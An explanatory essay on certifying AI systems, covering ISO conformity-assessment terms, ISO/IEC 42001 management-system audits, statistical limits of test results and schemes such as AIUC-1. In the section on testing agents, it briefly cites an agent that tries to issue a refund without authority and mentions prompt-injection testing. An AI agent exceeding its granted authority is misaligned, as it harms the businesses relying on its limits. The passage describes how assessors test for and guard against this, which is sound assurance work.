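# Independent certification of AI systems and the accountability of certifiers

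## What is a certificate, and who stands behind it?

In certification, an independent body examines something, such as a product, an organisation or a person, against written requirements and states in writing that it meets them. The practice developed around manufactured goods. Its vocabulary comes from a short list of terms that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) compiled for product certification. They have since extended these terms to services, management and, in the past few years, artificial intelligence.

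Suppose a software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants by comparing their applications with the job description. A hospital buys it to fill nursing posts, and a retail chain buys it to hire several thousand shop assistants before Christmas. Both buyers want to know whether the tool is any good.

### Why buyers want certificates

The vendor has most of the facts about the tool. Its engineers know which past applications the tool learned from, how often the ranking changes when they swap a man's name for a woman's, and which customers have complained. The hospital has seen only a demonstration and a brochure. To run a serious trial itself, it would need a large set of old applications with known outcomes, people able to run the tests, and access that the vendor may not grant. The retail chain would then have to pay for much the same trial again.

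When sellers know more than buyers about the quality of a product, economists call it an information asymmetry, and it hurts honest sellers as well as buyers. A buyer who cannot tell careful work from careless work will not pay extra for care, so the careful vendor earns nothing from months of testing. Announcing that its tool is better gains the vendor little, because a careless rival can say the same thing for free. A certificate can solve this problem if the careless rival would find it hard to get.

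*AI Certification*, a review of programmes and proposals for certifying AI, argues that certification can give firms a reason to adopt ethical principles and show outsiders that they have done so. It warns of two common failures. A vendor may earn the label without changing its practice, for example by writing a fairness policy for the examiner and then ignoring it. Or the vendor may do everything the programme requires and hiring gets no fairer, because the programme required the wrong things.

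The applicants have the least information. A nurse whom the tool ranks two-hundredth did not choose the vendor and may never learn that software did the ranking. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2012), the rulebook for bodies that certify products, counts members of the public among the parties with an interest in certification. But the vendor applies for the certificate, and the buyer is usually the one who asks to see it.

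In the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a working group of academics, auditors and technology companies listed weak demand from buyers among the main obstacles to AI certification. Certifiers have to train staff and build tests before they can sell anything, and they will not pay for this without some sign of a return. The group wanted governments to lead in creating demand, helped by private organisations with large purchasing budgets.

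### First, second and third parties

ISO sorts assessments by the examiner's relation to the thing examined. ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines these categories and the vocabulary that the other standards use.

When the vendor's own engineers test the ranking tool, the assessment is first-party. It is still first-party if the vendor hires a consultant and controls the work, so an outside firm's name on a report does not rule out a first-party assessment. A second party has an interest in using the tool, such as a hospital that tries it on last year's applications, or is a testing firm that does so on the hospital's behalf. ISO also counts consumer organisations and regulators that enforce consumer-protection law as second parties, because it regards them as representing users. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the tool.

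In this definition, "independent" means only free from another's control or authority. An independent certifier can still charge the vendor whose tool it judges, and ISO gives the payment of fees as an example of what a client must do to obtain or keep a product certificate. Freedom from bias has a separate name, impartiality. A product certifier counts as impartial if it has no conflicts of interest, or if it has resolved them so that they do not harm its work.

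### Evaluation, audit and certification

The ISO standards use these words for different stages, but people who work on AI often use them loosely, sometimes for the same piece of work.

An evaluation gathers facts. Product certifiers divide it into selection (deciding what to examine and drawing samples) and determination (finding out the characteristics of what they selected, for instance by testing). A tester might run 5,000 old applications through the ranking tool twice, changing only the names, and record how many applications change rank. Deciding whether that number is good enough is a separate step, and what people in AI call an "evaluation" often doesn't include it.

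ISO defines an audit as obtaining relevant information and judging it objectively to determine how far the object fulfils specified requirements. Someone must set those requirements before the audit begins. For example, if the rule is that changing the applicant's name may move no more than 2% of applications by over ten places in the ranking, the auditor compares the result with that rule. Audits also cover matters that no test of the software would reveal, such as whether the vendor keeps a record of complaints and who reads it. The findings may go only to the vendor's board.

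Certification adds a decision and a statement that others can rely on. Someone reviews the evidence and decides whether it shows that the tool meets the requirements. If it does, the certifier issues what ISO calls an attestation. ISO reserves the word "certification" for attestations by third parties. A vendor that vouches for its own tool makes a "declaration" in ISO's terms, although much of the AI literature, including *AI Certification*, calls this "self-certification". ISO has no special term for a second party's attestation.

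Each kind of certificate has a set of rules, called a scheme, which determines what happens after the certificate is issued. Many schemes require surveillance, in which the certifier later repeats some of the checks and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the results are bad. Others involve only type testing, an examination of a sample of the product with no later visits. Type testing may suit a kettle but is harder to defend for software that the vendor changes every month.

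A certificate is also only as informative as the requirement behind it, and ISO allows a requirement to be detailed or general. The Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society group thought this was a serious weakness in AI. Early drafts of AI standards either deliberately left "responsible" development undefined or defined it in great detail, in ways that did not necessarily match what governments or the public wanted. The group argued that governments, not technical committees, should settle such aims. ISO also notes that the assurance a certificate conveys does not, of itself, provide "contractual or other legal guarantees".

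### Four things a certifier can examine

"Certified AI" can mean that a certifier looked at the software itself or at something related to it, and a buyer needs to know which.

Certifying a person usually means an examination and a credential. Privacy specialists, for example, can earn credentials from the IAPP, a privacy association. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) has accredited four of these since 2015, according to Hulefeld's *IAPP certifications now globally recognized under new Multilateral Recognition Arrangement*. The bodies that award such credentials work under ISO/IEC 17024. ISO published a new edition of this standard in spring 2026, according to European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards*.

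A management system is the set of policies, roles, records and reviews by which an organisation controls an activity. Bodies that certify management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, and ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* lists systems built to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, among those they may certify. According to *Conformity assessment*, from the British standards body BSI, such a certificate demonstrates that the system conforms to the specified requirements, that it can consistently achieve the organisation's stated policy and objectives, and that the organisation has put it into effect. Because these objectives are the organisation's own, a vendor with modest aims for fairness could meet them consistently.

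A process is a set of activities that turns inputs into outputs, such as the steps by which the vendor checks each new release for bias. It is narrower than a management system, which covers how the vendor runs the whole activity. Certifiers of processes use ISO/IEC 17065, the same standard as for products, and BSI's *CAS/1* lists a 2019 technical report with guidelines and examples for process schemes. *AI Certification* found programmes for AI systems, individuals and organisations, but none for process management.

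The last kind of certificate covers the product itself, and it is the only kind that concerns the tool that ranks the applicants. ISO/IEC 17065 counts software as a product and also applies to services, which matters for a tool that customers rent over the internet.

For the two buyers, the four certificates would mean roughly this:

| Object of the certificate | What the hospital learns | What the retail chain learns |
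|---|---|---|
| A person, such as the vendor's privacy officer | One member of the vendor's staff knows the rules on personal data. Whether the tool ranks nurses sensibly remains unknown. | The same, with no indication of whether one trained officer is enough for the data of several thousand applicants. |
| The vendor's management system | The vendor has assigned responsibility for AI risks and reviews them. If the tool misjudges foreign nursing qualifications, there should be someone whose job is to deal with it. | The vendor has a working routine for complaints and changes, which is useful in a long contract. The error rate for shop assistants remains unknown. |
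| A process, such as the bias check before each release | Every version went through the same check. The check may have used no clinical posts. | Every version went through the same check, including the one that arrives in the middle of the Christmas hiring season. |
| The ranking tool itself | A named version met stated limits in stated tests. This is strong evidence if the tests covered nursing, and weak evidence otherwise. | The same version met the same limits. This is strong evidence if the tests covered large numbers of applicants with short work histories. |

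The most direct certificate is therefore also the one whose value differs most between the buyers. Buyers can check whether it covers their use by reading its scope, which under ISO/IEC 17065 identifies the product, the scheme, and the standards the product meets, with their publication dates. If the scope reads "applicant ranking, retail positions", a hospital learns very little from the certificate about how well the product ranks nurses.

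Certifiers can also combine the objects. ISO's *Information technology* (2025), which sets extra requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, allows a product scheme to use the vendor's management-system certificate to avoid repeating tests. This saves money, but the buyer should still ask which part of the evidence came from the tool.

### The chain above the certifier

A hospital that doubted the vendor must now trust the certifier, a company it may never have heard of. The usual safeguard is accreditation, in which an accreditation body examines the certifier and attests that it is competent, impartial and consistent in performing specific activities. The scope of the accreditation matters to a buyer because a certifier may be accredited to audit environmental management but not AI. Even when the scope does include AI, the accreditation body has assessed only the certifier,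 not the ranking tool.

The vendor of the ranking tool applies to a certifier, which works under ISO/IEC 17065 if it certifies the tool and under ISO/IEC 17021-1 if it certifies the vendor's management system. An accreditation body assesses the certifier against the same standard. Accreditation bodies follow ISO/IEC 17011, and their counterparts from other countries check them against it. Examples include the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, the Standards Council of Canada and the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States. Their authority can come from government, contracts or market acceptance. In the European Union it comes from the state, and each member country has one accreditation body, according to European Accreditation, the association of these bodies.

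An agreement among the accreditors is at the top of this system. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), or Global ACI, took over running it on 1 January 2026 from two older organisations, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) for certification and a sister body for laboratories. Members that sign the agreement treat each other's assessments as equivalent, which UKAS, the British accreditor, describes as "Accredited once, accepted everywhere." The IAF's own agreement covered 86 accreditation bodies and 100 economies in 2024 (IAF, 2025). In *Global Accreditation Cooperation*, ANAB expects the older organisations' marks to remain in use until at least January 2029.

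ISO writes the rules for this chain but is not part of it. It issues no certificates and lets nobody use its logo in connection with them, so a vendor that calls itself "ISO certified" can only have been certified by another body against an ISO standard. ISO's Committee on Conformity Assessment (CASCO) develops the standards for certifiers and accreditors, and a text becomes an international standard when at least 75% of the national bodies that vote approve it. A separate joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on artificial intelligence wrote the additional requirements for certifiers of AI management. ISO confirmed the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17065 in 2024, but a replacement has reached its final draft, and the German standards institute, DIN, invited comments on it until 28 October 2026, according to its *Conformity assessment* (2026).

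Much of the chain is optional. Accreditation is not compulsory, and ISO says that a certifier without it may still be reputable. The law can be stricter, as it is for the "notified bodies" that EU states designate to carry out assessments under product law. If a certifier claims accreditation, the hospital can check the claim with the accreditation body or, for many certificates, in the online database IAF CertSearch.

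"Accepted everywhere" also needs qualification. Germany's national accreditor, DAkkS (2026), attended Global ACI's meetings in April 2026 only as an observer, because it wanted changes to the new organisation's statutes before joining. It also pointed out that the arrangement produces mutual recognition only where a country refers to it in law or the parties to a voluntary scheme refer to it in a contract. A hospital that wants to rely on a foreign certificate for its ranking tool should therefore check its own country's rules and the scheme's terms, as well as the marks at the foot of the certificate.

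## What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate show?

The vendor could ask a certifier to examine how it manages AI instead of submitting the ranking tool for tests. The standard for this is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It is meant for organisations that develop, provide or use AI, so the hospital and the retail chain could also seek certification for how they use the tool. According to CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, a company that follows the standard has to decide who answers for its AI, weigh the risks, keep a record of its decisions, track how its systems perform and deal with any problems that come up.

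### What the vendor has to set up

The first three of ISO/IEC 42001's ten clauses cover scope, references and definitions. The other seven contain the requirements, in the same order as in ISO's standards for quality and information security. The vendor first identifies which AI it makes, whom that AI affects and what the management system covers (clause 4). Its directors adopt an AI policy and give named people responsibility for it (clause 5). The vendor then assesses risks and sets objectives (clause 6), provides staff, training and records (clause 7) and carries out its plans (clause 8). It checks the results through monitoring, internal audits and a review by top management (clause 9), and corrects what went wrong (clause 10).

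These clauses specify no error rate and no limit on how far changing an applicant's name may move them down the list, so the vendor sets both.

Clause 6 requires two assessments that are easy to confuse. The risk assessment covers threats to the vendor's own objectives for AI, such as a lawsuit from a rejected applicant. The impact assessment covers what the tool could do to individuals, groups and society, both in its intended use and in foreseeable misuse. If a nurse loses an interview because the tool misread her foreign diploma, that harm belongs in the impact assessment even if she never finds out and never sues. The vendor has to take the impact assessment into account in the risk assessment. It also has to repeat the impact assessment at planned intervals or when it proposes a significant change. ISO has published separate guidance on impact assessments, ISO/IEC 42005.

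Annex A of the standard lists controls, which are specific measures an organisation can take against its risks. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a guide by the consultancy Nexurion, identifies 38 controls under nine objectives. They cover AI policies, internal roles, resources, impact assessment, the system life cycle, data, information for users, responsible use, and dealings with suppliers and customers. One control is to document how the vendor will verify a system and by what criteria. Others are to record where its data came from and to give staff a way to report concerns.

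The vendor does not have to adopt all 38 controls in Annex A. It chooses the controls it needs to address its risks, checks them against Annex A to make sure it has missed nothing necessary, and adds its own if it needs more. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it uses and gives its reasons for including or excluding controls. A company that only uses a finished AI product, for example, might leave out the controls on development. Two certified companies can therefore have different sets of controls, and a buyer who wants to know which ones a company uses has to read its statement, because the certificate gives only the statement's version number. The certifier must keep the statement confidential unless the vendor publishes it, so the hospital should ask the vendor for a copy.

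### From application to renewal

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, sets out the steps of a certification. The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) reproduces much of that standard, together with the additions for AI. It is a checklist from NABCB, India's accreditor of certifiers, that certifiers fill in when they apply for accreditation.

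The vendor's application describes the requested scope, the vendor's sites, the work it outsources and any consultant who helped build the management system. The certifier checks that it has competent staff for the job, and it can decline the application, giving reasons. It must also ask what the vendor will not show. If the vendor refuses access to source code or raw data, the certifier decides whether it can still audit properly. If it cannot, the audit must wait until the vendor grants suitable access.

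In stage 1, the auditors mostly read the AI policy, the risk assessment and the other required documents. They judge whether the vendor is ready for stage 2 and write a report that they use to plan it. They also warn the vendor of anything that could count against it later, and the vendor gets time to fix it.

In stage 2 the auditors find out whether the vendor does what its documents describe. They interview staff, watch people work and examine records. An auditor might pick three releases of the ranking tool from the past year and ask to see the bias check that the vendor's procedure requires before each one. The auditors examine only a sample, and they must tell the vendor at the closing meeting that this leaves some uncertainty.

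If one of the three checks is missing, the auditor records a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a specific requirement, and sets out the evidence. The auditor may not suggest a cause or a fix, because that would be consulting. One missing record would probably be a minor nonconformity. If the vendor had never run the check, the nonconformity would be major, because it would cast doubt on whether the management system can achieve its purpose. The vendor analyses the cause and proposes a correction. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier only has to accept the plan, but for a major one it must verify the correction before granting the certificate. If it cannot do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2.

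The auditors recommend whether to grant the certificate, and someone who took no part in the audit decides. This separation protects against an auditor who has become too friendly with the client. But the decision-maker works mainly from the audit report, so the separation does little to make up for evidence the auditors never collected.

Auditdata (2026), a Danish software company, holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from April 2026 for using AI "to support software development, operation, and continual improvement of products", in consulting and in internal processes. The scope names no AI product. The certificate refers to version 2 of the statement of applicability, dated 12 March. The on-site audit ended on 2 April, the certifier made its decision on 9 April, and the first surveillance visit is due within a year of that decision. The certificate also includes a statement, required by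 the AI rules, that it "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services".

Surveillance audits follow at least once a calendar year. They are narrower than the first audit, but always include the vendor's internal audits, complaints, changes and old nonconformities. After a surveillance audit, the certifier may continue the certificate on the team leader's word, without the outside decision-maker, unless the leader reports a major problem. In the third year, the auditors examine the whole system again before the certificate expires. A certifier must suspend a client that fails seriously or persistently, or that refuses the audits. Suspension seldom lasts more than six months. If the client has not solved the problem by then, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope.

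For systems that are high-risk or serve sensitive purposes, the rules for AI require the certifier and the client to agree on surveillance beyond the yearly visits. This surveillance is tied to the client's own monitoring, with set parameters that can trigger another audit. The vendor might agree to report any release in which changing applicants' names alters the results for more of them than before. This is one of the more useful ideas in the rules, although the two parties choose the parameters themselves and a buyer has no right to see them.

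### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) issued in July 2025, sets rules for certifiers that audit AI management systems. It does not replace the general rulebook. Japan adopted it without technical changes on 20 August 2026, as JSA's *JIS Q 42006:2026* (2026). The European standards body CEN invited comments on its own version, *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026), until 10 October.

Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, one year of work related to AI systems, and 24 hours of training that includes AI management audits. Each must also have spent at least ten days auditing management systems, or taken part in three such audits, within the past five years. The audit team as a whole must understand machine learning and the client's line of business, and be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of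 the management system that failed. Certifiers may not outsource the work to another firm.

One year of work with AI is little preparation for an auditor who may have to question engineers at a leading AI laboratory, although the audit team can bring in technical experts. A team leader normally needs experience from at least three supervised audits against ISO/IEC 42001, but until the end of 2027 information security audits count instead. This exception was probably unavoidable, because few organizations had adopted the standard and so few people could have gained experience auditing against it.

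To keep certifiers impartial, the general rulebook already forbids them to offer consulting on management systems. For these clients, ISO extends the ban to consulting on information security, data protection and risk management, which a large audit firm might otherwise sell alongside the certificate. The certifier also may not perform the client's internal audits, even if it calls them "inspections" or "assessments". It may teach public courses and check before the audit whether a client is ready. It must carry insurance or an equivalent, in proportion to the client's turnover, which covers damage from breaches of organisational duties under the standard but not product liability.

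### How many days the auditors spend

ISO/IEC 42006 also contains a binding annex on audit time, so an outsider can estimate how much audit time a certificate represents. *JIS Q 42006*, the Japanese Standards Association's draft national edition, includes the full table. The calculation starts from the number of people who work on the AI life cycle under the organisation's control, with part-timers counted in proportion to their hours. External service providers do not count, although *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide from the adviser Sensiba, tells companies to include third-party vendors. A company that produces AI needs about 50% more audit days than one that only uses it.

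Suppose 60 people work on the ranking tool. The vendor produces AI and is subject to two sets of regulations. It has one high-risk system, seven contracts with outside suppliers, and three controls of its own beyond those in Annex A. The first line below comes from the binding table, and the additions come from an example method that certifiers may use to adjust it.

| Item | Auditor days |
|---|---|
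| AI producer, 46 to 65 people | 10.0 |
| Second set of regulations | 1.0 |
| One high-risk system | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Two supplier contracts beyond the first five | 0.2 |
| Three extra controls | 0.3 |
| Total for the initial audit | 12.0 to 13.5 |

A day is eight hours, so two auditors would need six or seven working days each, including planning and writing the report. At least 70% of the time should normally go to auditing the sites, in person or remotely. Surveillance takes about a third of the initial time each year, here four to four and a half days. Renewal takes at least two thirds of the initial time, here eight to nine days. The standard's second example method adjusts the base figure by a percentage. For this vendor it gives 11 to 15 days, so the two methods roughly agree.

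The starting figure depends on how many people build or run the AI, not on how many it affects. A vendor with eight such staff starts at five days, whether its tool ranks a thousand applicants a year or ten million. Certifiers are supposed to add time for the effect on individuals and society, but the published examples add little. In one, a company uses an AI system to track the working hours and efficiency of all 10,500 of its employees. The calculation gives 12 days, none of them for the system's sensitive purpose, because the example does not treat the system as high-risk. Yet *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) gives employment as an example of high-risk use under the EU's AI Act.

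### Who holds certificates in 2026

Several of the best-known AI companies hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. CEPA names OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and IBM. Anthropic has made its certificate available on its Trust Center, a site where customers can check its security and compliance. Schellman, an American certifier, certified Oracle and audited IBM. The holders are not all technology companies. SGS's *Certifying the First Legislative Body Worldwide Against ISO/IEC 42001* (2026) announced in February that Bahrain's Council of Representatives had become the first parliament to be certified.

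Certificates vary a good deal in scope. Microsoft describes its certificate as covering Azure AI Foundry Models, which include the OpenAI models it offers through its cloud, and Security Copilot, an assistant for security staff. That description does not include other Microsoft products that use AI. IBM's certificate covers Granite, its family of open models.

Nobody has an exact count of organisations certified to ISO/IEC 42001. NovelVista, a training company, estimates from industry compilations that there were about 350 by mid-2026, and notes that ISO keeps no official global count. The figure is rough, but it is consistent with a statement from the certifier BSI (2026) in April that "only a small number of organizations" had passed. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001, the quality standard, and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security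 standard. One reason for the gap is that certifiers have only recently become ready. According to CEPA, UKAS accredited BSI, its first certifier for the AI standard, in January 2026.

### Does a well-run process make a safe system?

The main criticism of the certificate is that it covers how the organisation works but doesn't establish whether its AI is safe. The description is correct, and people who sell services around the standard agree with it. Nexurion, for example, calls the certificate "not proof a model is safe". Nor does the certificate prove that the organisation complies with the law, since the general rulebook includes a note that such an audit is not a legal compliance audit.

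Suppose the vendor's procedure requires a bias check on 200 applications for retail jobs before each release. The vendor runs the check every time, keeps the records and passes its audit. Because the sample includes no nurses, the tool continues to mark down foreign nursing diplomas, yet the certificate is still accurate. Auditors have some power to prevent this. They must confirm that the risk assessment covers everything in scope and that the vendor has identified the controls it needs, so a good auditor would ask why the check leaves out nursing when hospitals buy the tool. But if the vendor then adds 20 nurses to the sample, the standard contains no figure the auditor could cite to argue that 20 is too few.

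Agarwal and Nene divide AI governance into five layers: laws, standards, assessment procedures, measuring tools and certification. ISO/IEC 42001 is in the second layer, while methods for measuring a classifier's accuracy or a neural network's robustness belong in the third. An organisation can obtain a management system certificate without using the third or fourth layer, because it decides which measurements to make. Covering those layers would require tests of the AI system itself.

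Companies also blur the difference when they announce their certificates. Microsoft writes that its certification demonstrates that its models are "validated by an independent third party". An IBM vice-president called Granite "the first open model family to meet that bar". Under the general rulebook, certifiers must forbid clients to refer to a management-system certificate in a way that implies the certifier has certified a product. Both statements come close to breaking this rule, and a buyer in a hurry would probably think that someone had tested the models.

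Defenders of the standard reply that much harm begins with process failures. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the crash primarily to the safety driver, who was not watching the road. It also found that the software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and that the company had assessed its safety risks inadequately and supervised its drivers poorly. An auditor who asked for the risk assessments and supervision records would have had a fair chance of noticing the last two problems, but finding the gap in the software might have required a test.

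The second part of the reply is that a test result applies to one version of the ranking tool and may be out of date after the next release, whereas the vendor's routine for checking releases carries over to the new version. *AI Certification* similarly advises certification programmes to emphasise governance criteria of lasting value, such as ethics training for developers, and to adjust the technical criteria as the technology changes.

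I find the reply convincing as a reason to want the certificate, but not as a reason to stop there.

 The two kinds of evidence answer different questions, and the hospital needs both.

### What the older standards suggest

No one has been able to measure whether organisations certified to ISO/IEC 42001 cause less harm, because the standard is too new and too few organisations hold the certificate. Researchers have studied older management standards for much longer, with moderately encouraging results.

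In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel followed nearly 1,000 companies in California and compared those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Comparing similar companies matters because well-run companies may be more likely to seek a certificate, but it cannot remove differences the researchers could not observe. The evidence of benefits was clearest for the business itself and weak for safety, which is closer to what a buyer of AI wants to know about.

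The environmental standard, ISO 14001, is a closer parallel, because pollution harms outsiders just as a bad ranking harms applicants. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining the standard improved their compliance with government regulations. ISO 14001 sets no emission limits of its own, so this is some evidence that a pure process standard can change results. But those facilities already had legal limits, which inspectors enforced. Where the law sets no limit for an AI system, an organization has fewer definite targets for its management system.

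Certificates can also hide large differences between the organisations that hold them. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann, 2011) found that, among facilities certified to ISO 14001, those that put the standard into practice thoroughly had better environmental performance than those that did so poorly. There is less evidence on information security certificates. *The Impact of ISO 27001 Certification on Firm Performance* (Carol Hsu and colleagues, 2016) found no significant effect on companies' financial performance, a measure that reveals little about whether they suffered fewer breaches.

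A similar study of AI would need an outcome to count, as Levine and Toffel counted injuries and Potoski and Prakash counted violations. Agarwal and Nene found that most jurisdictions do not legally require anyone to report AI incidents and have no standard way of classifying them.

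## How can an AI system itself be tested and certified?

A vendor can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even if nobody has measured how often its ranking tool gets an application wrong. Certifying the tool itself requires measuring that error rate.

### From a claim to a certificate

"The ranking tool" is too vague a description to certify. The product may combine a language model from an outside supplier, the vendor's written instructions to that model, a program that extracts text from CVs, and settings that each customer can change. A fuller description might list the model version, instructions, data sources, connected tools, permissions and the points at which a person must approve an action. These items come from *Response to Consultation*, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup that certifies AI systems, submitted in July 2026 to the Financial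 Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The certifier also has to specify how the product will be used. For the hospital, the certificate might cover version 4.2 when it is used to rank applicants for nursing posts in English, with a recruiter who reads every application before rejecting it.

Next, the vendor and the certifier need a claim that someone can test. Testers can check whether changing the applicant's name moves fewer than 1% of nursing applications by more than ten places, but they can't test whether the tool "is fair". The choice of measure matters because a name swap would not reveal, for example, that a tool sends few women to interview because it marks down part-time work. The two sides should also agree on the limit before the test, since a vendor that already knows its tool scored 1.8% will have a reason to argue for a limit of 2%.

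The test cases should be new to the vendor, because engineers who have seen them can tune the tool to pass, even without meaning to. The certifier then compares the results with the limit and decides whether to certify the tool, preferably leaving that decision to someone who did not run the tests. The certificate needs an end date and rules for what the vendor monitors, which changes it must report, and when the certifier will retest the tool or withdraw the certificate.

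Assessing AI agents, which take actions as well as producing text, involves more kinds of evidence. AIUC gives the example of an agent that tries to issue a refund without authority. An assessor examines the configuration that restricts the agent to approved payment tools, its transaction limits and the log of its past actions. Testers then try to make the agent exceed its authority. The final record contains the pass mark, the failures, the repairs, the retest and the remaining risk. In AIUC's account, the financial institution that uses the agent, not the assessor, decides whether that risk is acceptable.

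### How much a clean test shows

Suppose the testers swap names on 300 nursing applications and none moves by more than ten places. The tool's true failure rate could still be above zero, because the testers may have been lucky. Let *p* be the share of all such applications on which the tool would fail. If the cases are independent of each other, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The testers want the largest *p* that would still produce a clean run one time in 20:

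(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because if the true rate were any higher, all *n* tests would pass less than 5% of the time. So 300 tests without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support the claim that it is below 0.1%.

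| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a tool failing once in 200 cases passes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 90% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 74% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 22% |
| 900 | 0.33% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | less than one in a million |

An auditor can use the top row to make an argument that ISO/IEC 42001 does not provide. Even if a vendor adds 20 nurses to its bias check and finds no problem, the tool might still fail on one nurse in eight.

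The right-hand column shows that a strict test can reject a tool that meets the limit. A tool that fails once in 200 cases is well within a 1% limit, yet it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without a failure. A certifier can reduce this problem by testing more cases and allowing one failure. At most one failure in 475 cases also supports "below 1%", and the same tool would have a 31% chance of passing under this rule. Larger samples with more permitted failures would raise its chance further, but they cost more to test.

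The calculation applies only to the kind of case the testers sampled. If a system passes 300 tests on applications for shop work, those results can't be used to estimate its failure rate on applications for nursing jobs. The cases must also be independent of each other. Testing 300 rewordings of one nurse's CV provides an amount of evidence closer to that of one test than of 300.

Repeated attempts also weaken the result. A tool with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 cases without a failure. If the vendor can try ten times with fresh cases and publish only the success, the chance of at least one clean run rises to about 40%, so a certifier should record every attempt. The result is weaker still if the engineers repair each failure and rerun the same 300 cases, because they will eventually get a clean run, and the rule of three does not apply to it.

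Even a valid upper limit on an AI system's failure rate can leave many people exposed to failures. If a tool ranks ten million applicants a year, a failure rate of 0.1% means 10,000 failures a year.

### AIUC-1 and the accountants

AIUC's standard for agents, AIUC-1, is one of the few schemes in which the certifier keeps testing after it issues the certificate. It dates from 2025 and contains more than 50 controls for security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and harm to society. Outside auditors assess the company's controls, while AIUC tests the agent, reviews the auditors' material and issues the certificate. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, for example, offers the audit of policies and operations but not the test attacks on the agent.

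AIUC-1 certification usually takes four to ten weeks, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by Fin, which sells a customer-service agent and holds the certificate. The certificate is valid for 12 months if the agent undergoes technical tests at least every three months. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so two certificates may refer to different versions. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation as an AIUC-1 auditor, says companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reuse some of their controls.

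KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, obtained an AIUC-1 certificate in August 2026 for its own agent, aIQ Capture. CFO Dive reported that the agent went through more than 900 tests, which covered invented answers, high-risk subjects, unsafe content and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. According to KPMG, the tests found no critical or major vulnerability.

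If these had been 900 independent cases of one kind, the rule of three would put the rate of major failures below 0.33%. But they covered at least four kinds of risk, and with 225 tests of each, the upper bound for any one kind would be 1.3%. However large the sample, a low average failure rate gives less assurance against attacks than it does for ordinary use, because an attacker who finds the one wording that works will use it every time.

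Buyers should also ask when the clean result came. According to Fin, the tests identify vulnerabilities and the company deals with them before the final report. This improves the product, but the clean result is good evidence only if the testers then used new cases.

Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, raises further doubts in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the company seeking certification decides which agent to submit and how much of its surroundings to include. In the categories that depend on judgement, such as safety and harm to society, documents alone can satisfy some requirements. AIUC also accredits the auditors itself, whereas an outside accreditation body assesses certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. In addition, AIUC sells insurance for the agents it certifies. Its founders reply that this gives them a reason to be strict,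 because they would lose money if a certified agent caused damage. The reply has some force for losses that the policy covers, but some harms are unlikely to lead to a claim, as when a nurse never learns that she missed an interview.

In October 2026, AIUC partnered with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). According to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026), the two organisations describe their joint certification as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) explains that it combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an examination in which a licensed independent accountant assesses an organisation's controls over its information systems. Many business customers already demand a SOC 2 examination from software suppliers.

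The two examinations complement each other quite well. An agent may resist every attack in the test and still be unsafe if any employee of the vendor can rewrite its instructions without leaving a record. Someone who only attacks the agent would probably miss that weakness, but an accountant doing a SOC 2 examination would look for it. The accountant is also licensed by a body other than AIUC. But the SOC 2 criteria may soon change too, since the AICPA has opened a consultation on revising them (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*).

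### Other schemes for systems

UL 3115, from the American product-safety company UL, works on a slower cycle. The certificate lasts three years with annual surveillance, according to AI CERTS's *UL 3115*. If a ranking tool had a new release every month, its certificate would outlast about 35 versions. UL published the document on 31 October 2025 and began selling certification three days later. It intends the certificate to supplement existing safety standards for particular products.

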